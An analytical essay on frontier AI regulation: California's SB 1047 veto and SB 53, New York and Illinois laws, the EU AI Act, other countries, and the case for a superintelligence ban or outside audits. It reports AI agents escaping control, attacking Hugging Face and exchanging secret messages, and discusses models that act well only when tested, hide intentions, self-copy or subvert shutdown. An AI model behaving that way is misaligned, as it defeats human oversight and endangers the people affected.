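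The appeals' influence is clearest in the content of the bills. In March 2026, Beyer and Sara Jacobs sought transparency from developers about how they build and train models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). In December, the same two members proposed government evaluators inside the companies and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow. Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators in September, and the AI workers' letter had made "pacing" a common term in July. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to tackle pacing directly. The hack probably made the bill's sponsors bolder, but they seem to have taken at least some of their remedies from the appeals.

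The appeals also provoked resistance. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI, although Cruz also called the danger "scary stuff". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

The appeals also did not bring a vote on a frontier bill in either chamber, and lack of time only partly explains this. In September, Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up federal permits and, as introduced, protect households from the electricity costs of data centers. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it on November 9, and Trump signed it on December 3. Its sponsors had a head start because the House had passed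 a permitting bill the previous December. The frontier bills had no such history of votes, and their sponsors were still rewriting them the week Trump signed Capito's bill.

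## What US states and other governments have done

The European Union adopted rules for the most powerful AI models in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws since September 2025. South Korea and Japan have general AI laws that affect frontier developers to different degrees. Sam Altman and others proposed in 2023 that governments require a license to train a model, but none of these governments requires one. The United Kingdom promised a law on the most powerful models but had not introduced one by December 2025.

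### California's veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of compute. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a kill switch. Companies that rented out large amounts of compute would have had to check on their customers. Many of these requirements resembled the Future of Life Institute's 2023 recommendations. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

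Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI's leaders and Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House, opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported two years later. The State Assembly passed the bill in late August by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

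Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored how people would use a model and would apply strict standards to a large system even for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did not.

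These reasons do not fit together very well. Covering smaller models would have burdened more companies, and a law based on uses would have missed models that do harm before they go on sale. A year later Newsom signed a law whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers. His veto message noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributed the veto to the tech industry's objections.

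After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by roughly two years. Under the bill, an auditor might have examined OpenAI's safeguards before the attack, but could easily have missed the previously unknown software flaw through which the agents escaped. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret it, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

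### SB 53 and its first year

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025 and recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, as his office announced on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He also added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed it before the bill reached the governor. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

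The law left out the kill switch, the annual audits and the duties for compute providers. It mostly requires disclosure, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS noted that public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above the compute threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the real number may well be higher.

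In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) defends starting with disclosure because lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards, and the state collects evidence for later laws. The public will see little of this evidence. Companies send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain them through a public records request. The governor and legislators can receive the reports, but possibly without whatever a company calls a trade secret. In 2027, the office is due to start producing its own report on incidents.

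The first public dispute over the law came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Similar disputes are likely because the law holds companies to documents they write themselves.

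At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute each of these conditions in the Hugging Face case. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require proof of danger before a report, because officials need reports to find out how dangerous an incident was. This requirement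 is the most serious flaw in the three laws, and it would be fairly easy to fix.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. That month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws could make it easier to mandate audits, which SB 53 does not do.

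California's strongest action against a developer so far is Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI. Bonta accuses the company of misleading statements about its safety and of creating a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community, through its testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, so an order to change how it tests models would matter much more.

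OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the company had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported in November.

### New York and Illinois

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed amendments that City & State New York (2025) called "a complete rewrite", and legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut in negotiations. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in the next session. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025,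 eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act will take effect on January 1, 2027.

The final text largely follows California's. It omits the mandatory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections of earlier versions, and CSIS called the loss of the whistleblower protections "a missed opportunity".

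Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, becoming the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by independent third parties. The bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The near-unanimous votes are good evidence that mandatory audits can win support from both parties, even without a recent disaster.

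The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety-framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Audits will therefore start almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Illinois also barred its cities from regulating AI, though states resent similar preemption when Congress proposes it.

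Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that their similar laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers sell everywhere. This weakens the argument that federal preemption is needed to spare companies 50 conflicting sets of rules, at least for frontier models.

CSIS reviewed six state bills and found that the strictest had failed and that those resembling AI companies' existing practices had become law. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in June. None of the newer state bills required a kill switch, though Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the idea in Congress that July.

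### The sponsors appeal to the companies

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published on September 3, 2026, the main sponsors of the three state laws asked all frontier developers to immediately set up a pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The signers included Wiener and the Illinois sponsors, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen.

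The request followed new findings about how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the July attack. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, also linked it to the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber ability. The five legislators thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but insisted it would not replace government action.

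The people who had just written the country's strongest AI laws did not expect those laws to be enough. But the letter included no deadline, no limit on the rate of progress, and no consequence for a company that refused. Within ten days, Dario Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, but the White House accord later that month put no limit on speed. Wiener, who was running for Congress with the help of large donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, did not ask for a full pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download open models.

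### The European Union

On April 17, 2023, within a month of the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published a letter in response. They rejected the pause letter's more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI was developing faster than expected. They asked President Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to call a world summit on AI. They also promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

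The Commission's original draft regulated AI mainly by its use, as IBM wanted American rules to do, and contained little about general-purpose models. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a text with duties for developers of foundation models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany both had young AI companies that hoped to compete with the American ones. In December negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that posed a "systemic risk".

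Under the final act, providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Providers of these larger models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. This partly answers Newsom's objection that small models may be dangerous too. According to public estimates used by CSIS, about 18 models were above the 10^25 threshold in May 2026.

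The act is vague about how a company should carry out these duties. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories have to use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. Industry complained that this went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, thought that companies should not assess their own work.

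Signatories must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A company may therefore have to report a breach that injured nobody. It would not have to do so under three of the four categories in the American state laws.

The act applies in stages.

- **August 1, 2024:** The act enters into force.
- **February 2, 2025:** Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, begin to apply.
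- **August 2, 2025:** The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply to new models.
- **August 2, 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **August 2, 2027:** Providers must bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. *All Eyes on AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the EU's legislators agreed on amendments to the act in 2026. The proposed delay did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so the rules for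 those models, which legislators added last, have come into use before much of what the Commission first proposed.

### The United Kingdom and ControlAI's campaign

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Ministers first suggested that a bill would come within about a year. They then delayed it, reportedly in part to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and by the summer of 2025 were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

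ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, tried to hold the government to its promise. From late 2024, its staff asked legislators from several parties for private meetings, explained why experts feared that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and invited them to support a short public statement. By May 2025, one staff member had briefed more than 70 legislators. The group also gave the public an online tool for writing to their representatives.

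*More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025. They included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defense secretary. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that most lawmakers had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. If so, patient briefings are probably more effective than another open letter.

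The total includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on bills at Westminster. The signatories also asked for much less than ControlAI wants. They warned that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but called on the government only to deliver its promised "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Miotti wanted countries to prohibit superintelligence and restrict the technologies that lead to it, but signing the statement did not commit lawmakers to support that.

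The campaign did not quickly change the government's position. A spokesperson for the science department told Friedman that AI was "already regulated in the UK" under existing rules and that the government still wanted the country's laws to be ready for the challenges ahead.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring. Developers of the most advanced systems, those above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor safety incidents. Large foreign providers need a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would do little to deter a frontier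 developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give guidance. The act contains no fines, so a company that ignores the guidance mostly risks damage to its reputation.

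### The laws compared

| Jurisdiction | Law | First proposed | In force | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | February 2024 | Never; vetoed September 29, 2024 | No |
| California | SB 53 | 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Yes |
| New York | RAISE Act | 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Yes, once in force |
| Illinois | SB 315 | 2025, in an earlier bill | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, once in force |
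| European Union | AI Act | April 2021 | August 1, 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2, 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Promised bill on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024; no bill by December 2025 | Not enacted | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 2024, after earlier bills lapsed | January 22, 2026 | Yes, with very small fines |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | February 2025 | June 2025, in full from September 2025 | Only a duty to cooperate, without fines |

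## The case for a ban or a pause

Laws passed so far let developers build increasingly powerful models as long as they document, test or report on them. Some people think such rules can never be enough and want governments to halt the most advanced work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT, make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group PauseAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and some current employees of AI companies also want a halt, though they disagree about how long it should last and what it should cover.

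Most of those calling for a ban or a pause do not oppose AI as such. PauseAI objected when Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* labeled it anti-AI, and said most of its members considered themselves techno-optimists.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody may soon build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control it reliably.
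3. Nobody could undo a failure of control.
4. Governments should therefore stop its development until somebody has shown that it is safe.

Advocates argue that superintelligence may be near, citing forecasts by company insiders and AI that writes most of its developers' code and proves famous theorems. Skeptics see the coding and the proofs as narrow successes. A computer can check a program or a proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work, but much human work offers no such test. Forecasts of human-level AI have also been wrong since the 1950s. Advocates answer that a realistic chance is enough to justify acting now, since laws take years to write, and that a ban on superintelligence would cost little if nobody was about to build it. This is a good defense of the ban but a much weaker one of a pause on today's models, which would be expensive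 whether or not superintelligence was near.

Yudkowsky and Soares base the second premise on how developers make AI. Developers adjust a model's weights until it behaves well on the training examples, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce that behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because that taste led them to energy-rich food. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without the calories. A powerful AI might likewise pursue something its makers never intended.

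Senator Bernie Sanders relies more on recent events. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the tens of thousands of secret messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July, and the nearly two weeks the company took to discover the breach. Critics can call such incidents ordinary security lapses. For example, a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Advocates reply that people will always misconfigure things, and that methods that restrain current models may fail on a model that can recognize a test and behave well until it ends. The incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their current models. They do not prove that control is impossible, but the argument requires only that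 nobody has achieved it yet.

The third premise matters most, because ordinary regulation can deal with failures that come gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve for repairs. A system more capable than its makers could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before they tried to switch it off. Many researchers instead expect small failures to come first, early enough to learn from, and the Hugging Face attack did lead OpenAI to pause training. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems would carry over to much stronger ones, and nobody can test this without building a stronger system.

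Someone could accept all three premises and still hesitate over the conclusion, since a halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Irreplaceable's campaign page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so even if superintelligence could end death, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay. At a 1% risk, the expected deaths from AI fall to 80 million, far fewer than the deaths during the delay. The case for waiting is much stronger if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. But all these calculations assume that the extra time would make the eventual system much safer,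 which depends on what researchers could learn during a halt.

Advocates want developers to bear the burden of proof. In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders compared AI companies with toy manufacturers and restaurants, which the authorities would not let keep hurting their customers (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). The comparison is fair about who should bear the burden, but a toy company knows which tests its product must pass, and nobody has yet devised such a test for superintelligence.

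### Three kinds of halt

A temporary pause ends on a set date or after a set event. The 2023 pause letter asked for at least six months. A conditional prohibition, such as the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, has no end date and lasts until a standard is met. A permanent ban has no such condition, so lawmakers would have to repeal it to end it.

These arrangements differ mainly in who must act to end them. A six-month pause ends on its own, whereas developers would have to persuade scientists and the public to end the Statement's prohibition. Supporters do not always use "pause" and "ban" this way. PauseAI, despite its name, wants a conditional prohibition that would halt training of the most powerful general models worldwide until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more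 than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

One company has paused on its own. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress on security by then. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research runs were continuing. Common Dreams overstated the delay by calling it a halt to development over fears of losing control. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Advocates of a ban could hardly accept that proposal, since it assumes that a superintelligence will be built.

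| Halt | What it stops | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passage of at least six months |
| Anthropic's delay (2026) | Pretraining one flagship model | The company's own judgment, in January at the earliest |
| Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | Development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
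| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Ban in the Sanders–Casar bill | Development and deployment of superintelligence | A new act of Congress |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

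The ban covers any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This wording comes from the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The European Union uses the same threshold for its stricter requirements. It covers several times as many models as the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold, so the choice of number greatly affects how many developers would have to stop.

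A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would write the rules. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that companies would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. This is close to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, except that companies would have to pause until licensing began.

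The department would also monitor models throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, trying to destroy a superintelligence after it was built would be too late, and the department could succeed only by preventing anyone from finishing one.

A court could dissolve a company that broke the law, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors liken to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. These threats would probably deter large American companies, which have a great deal to lose. Because the penalties are so severe, it is also important that developers can tell in advance what the law forbids.

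The condition for ending the pause is the weakest part of the design. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department short of staff, while one who wanted to help the industry could end it quickly by filling the posts and approving minimal rules. Congress could reduce both risks by specifying the minimum content of the rules and a deadline for writing them.

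Some of the bill's supporters work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", the Associated Press reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Their endorsements are stronger evidence of support for a ban than general statements of worry, which many opponents of a ban also make. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China to end the race, praised the bill's sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

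Other critics object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly on September 15 that domestic guardrails were the best way to show the United States was serious about a deal, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide.

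Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Casar had said that it should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which they since have. HotNews' *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, relaying an Axios report, reported that the idea was gaining ground among progressives. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals. The bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", so it is very unlikely to become law before 2029. It may have more influence in negotiations, because it makes audits and embedded evaluators look moderate.

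In September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, unveiled a bill to ban any "system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*.

### A hard case for the definition

Today's best AI models already resemble a system that beats every human at mathematics and programming but does worse than an ordinary professional at most other work, such as running a project, treating patients or negotiating a contract.

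The sponsors' first wording might well have banned a system that outperforms humans only in mathematics and programming. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Mathematics and programming contain an enormous range of tasks, and a good programming agent can easily acquire new tools. By September 23 the sponsors had removed "match" and changed "a broad range" to "most". The new wording would probably allow the system, because mathematics and programming are only two domains.

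But the answer depends on how a court counts domains or tasks. According to Stan, the bill text refers to "most domains or tasks", and software written by the system might be able to do most of the tasks on a list of what office workers do on computers. The release also doesn't specify whether the system must beat an average person, the best specialist or a team of specialists. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would ask the court to strike down the law as too vague, which US courts can do when a criminal law doesn't give fair notice of what it prohibits.

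The other half of the definition raises a different problem. An outstanding programmer may also be an outstanding hacker, and a system that could take over much of the internet might be able to disempower a government even if it were bad at negotiating. Sobel's definition focuses on this danger and omits the comparison with humans. It is closer to what people fear, but only a catastrophe would show conclusively that a system met it, and no regulator has a test for it.

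The Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 to evaluate advanced AI uses a narrower definition. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a superintelligence under that bill must operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. The mathematician-programmer would not meet this definition. That is sensible for a bill that only orders evaluations of the most extreme systems, but a ban that applied only to systems with all these features might come too late.

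The Sanders–Casar bill would cover the system in other ways. If its developers used 10^25 operations or more, the pause would apply regardless of the system's abilities, and they would need a charter afterward. The bill also targets "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call described a ban on systems that display them, while Stan described self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. A ban on any system able to deceive people would cover nearly every chatbot, since any fluent model can write a convincing lie. The ability to do AI research is a much better target. A system that excels at mathematics and programming might help build a successor that excels at everything else, and Casar told reporters the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement.

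### From PauseAI to "Freeze AI Now"

The street campaign began with small PauseAI demonstrations in several countries in May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul. PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience. That year Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who had met through the group but wanted direct action, helped found Stop AI in San Francisco. In September 2025 Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and another activist began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

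Confrontation drew press coverage but damaged Stop AI, which lost momentum after one of its leaders accused a cofounder of assault. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups faced questions in April 2026 after an attack on Altman.

Marches drew more people, though still not many. About 300 people walked past technology companies' offices in London in February 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the organizers considered it the largest protest ever devoted to the risks of AI. According to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), nearly 200 people protested in San Francisco in March under the banner "Stop the AI Race" and asked the leading labs to pause together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined.

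That same month Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers. Its draft text (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The moratorium brought together people worried about extinction and the much larger number worried about electricity bills, but companies could still have trained models in their existing data centers.

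In the autumn, the new advocacy group Irreplaceable tried to build that wider coalition. With 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, it called a national walkout for October 20 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its page quotes Amodei and Altman alongside Jacob Coxon, but both chief executives want to slow development, not freeze it.

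Irreplaceable's model is the campaign of the early 1980s to freeze the nuclear arms race. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in three districts of western Massachusetts approved the idea that year, and in June 1982 about a million people rallied for it in New York. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an extract from Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, attributes much of this success to a demand that was easy to understand and applied to both countries. Forsberg thought the public disliked one-sided measures. The Sanders–Casar bill differs from her proposal because it would pause American development before China had agreed to anything.

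Irreplaceable claims that after the rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but this simplifies the history. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate did not, and voters reelected Ronald Reagan by a landslide in 1984. He then signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles, though historians dispute how much credit the marchers deserve. At the end of November, another campaign to freeze AI made the same comparison. The conservative writer Noah Rothman (2026) attacked it in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Governments also had little commercial reason to keep building warheads, whereas AI companies have customers and investors who would resist a freeze.

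Advocates of a halt also expect it to produce better laws. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that a pause would keep AI from advancing while lawmakers worked, and Sanders and Casar put the same idea into their bill by making the pause last until the rules are ready. Companies can now train whatever they like until a law passes, but a pause would cost them money until the rules were finished, so they would press Congress and the department to finish them. They would also press for weak rules. And officials would be writing standards for models that nobody was allowed to build, without the evidence that Amodei thinks only more capable models can provide.

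Irreplaceable itself does not expect a quick halt. Its *Our Plan* plans for a coalition in 2027, pressure on candidates in 2028, legislation in 2029 and binding rules by January 1, 2030. Mass movements take years to build, but Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covers the next decade, and more than three years of that decade would have passed by 2030.

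## The case for outside checks on the most advanced models

Many lawmakers who have answered the appeals would let development continue as long as people outside the companies can inspect the most advanced models and, under the stronger proposals, stop a dangerous one. They do not want to rely on another round of promises. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois take this approach, as do the three serious frontier bills in Congress. Some developers accept parts of it. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

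The proposals range from mild to strict. A developer might have to:

1. publish a safety plan and follow it;
2. report serious incidents to the government;
3. submit to outside audits;
4. meet safety standards that the government sets;
5. obtain approval before releasing a model;
6. accept limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow.

### Why outsiders should check

A company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to rivals that do not. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, called this a "collective action problem" and argued that it makes voluntary self-regulation hard to sustain, MeriTalk reported. A law that binds every competitor removes much of this risk. It also gives officials a source of information other than the companies.

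Unlike a halt, outside checks let people keep benefiting from new models and let safety researchers keep studying capable ones. But they depend on tests that reveal a danger in time. That dependence will not reassure anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that there would be no second chance after a first failure.

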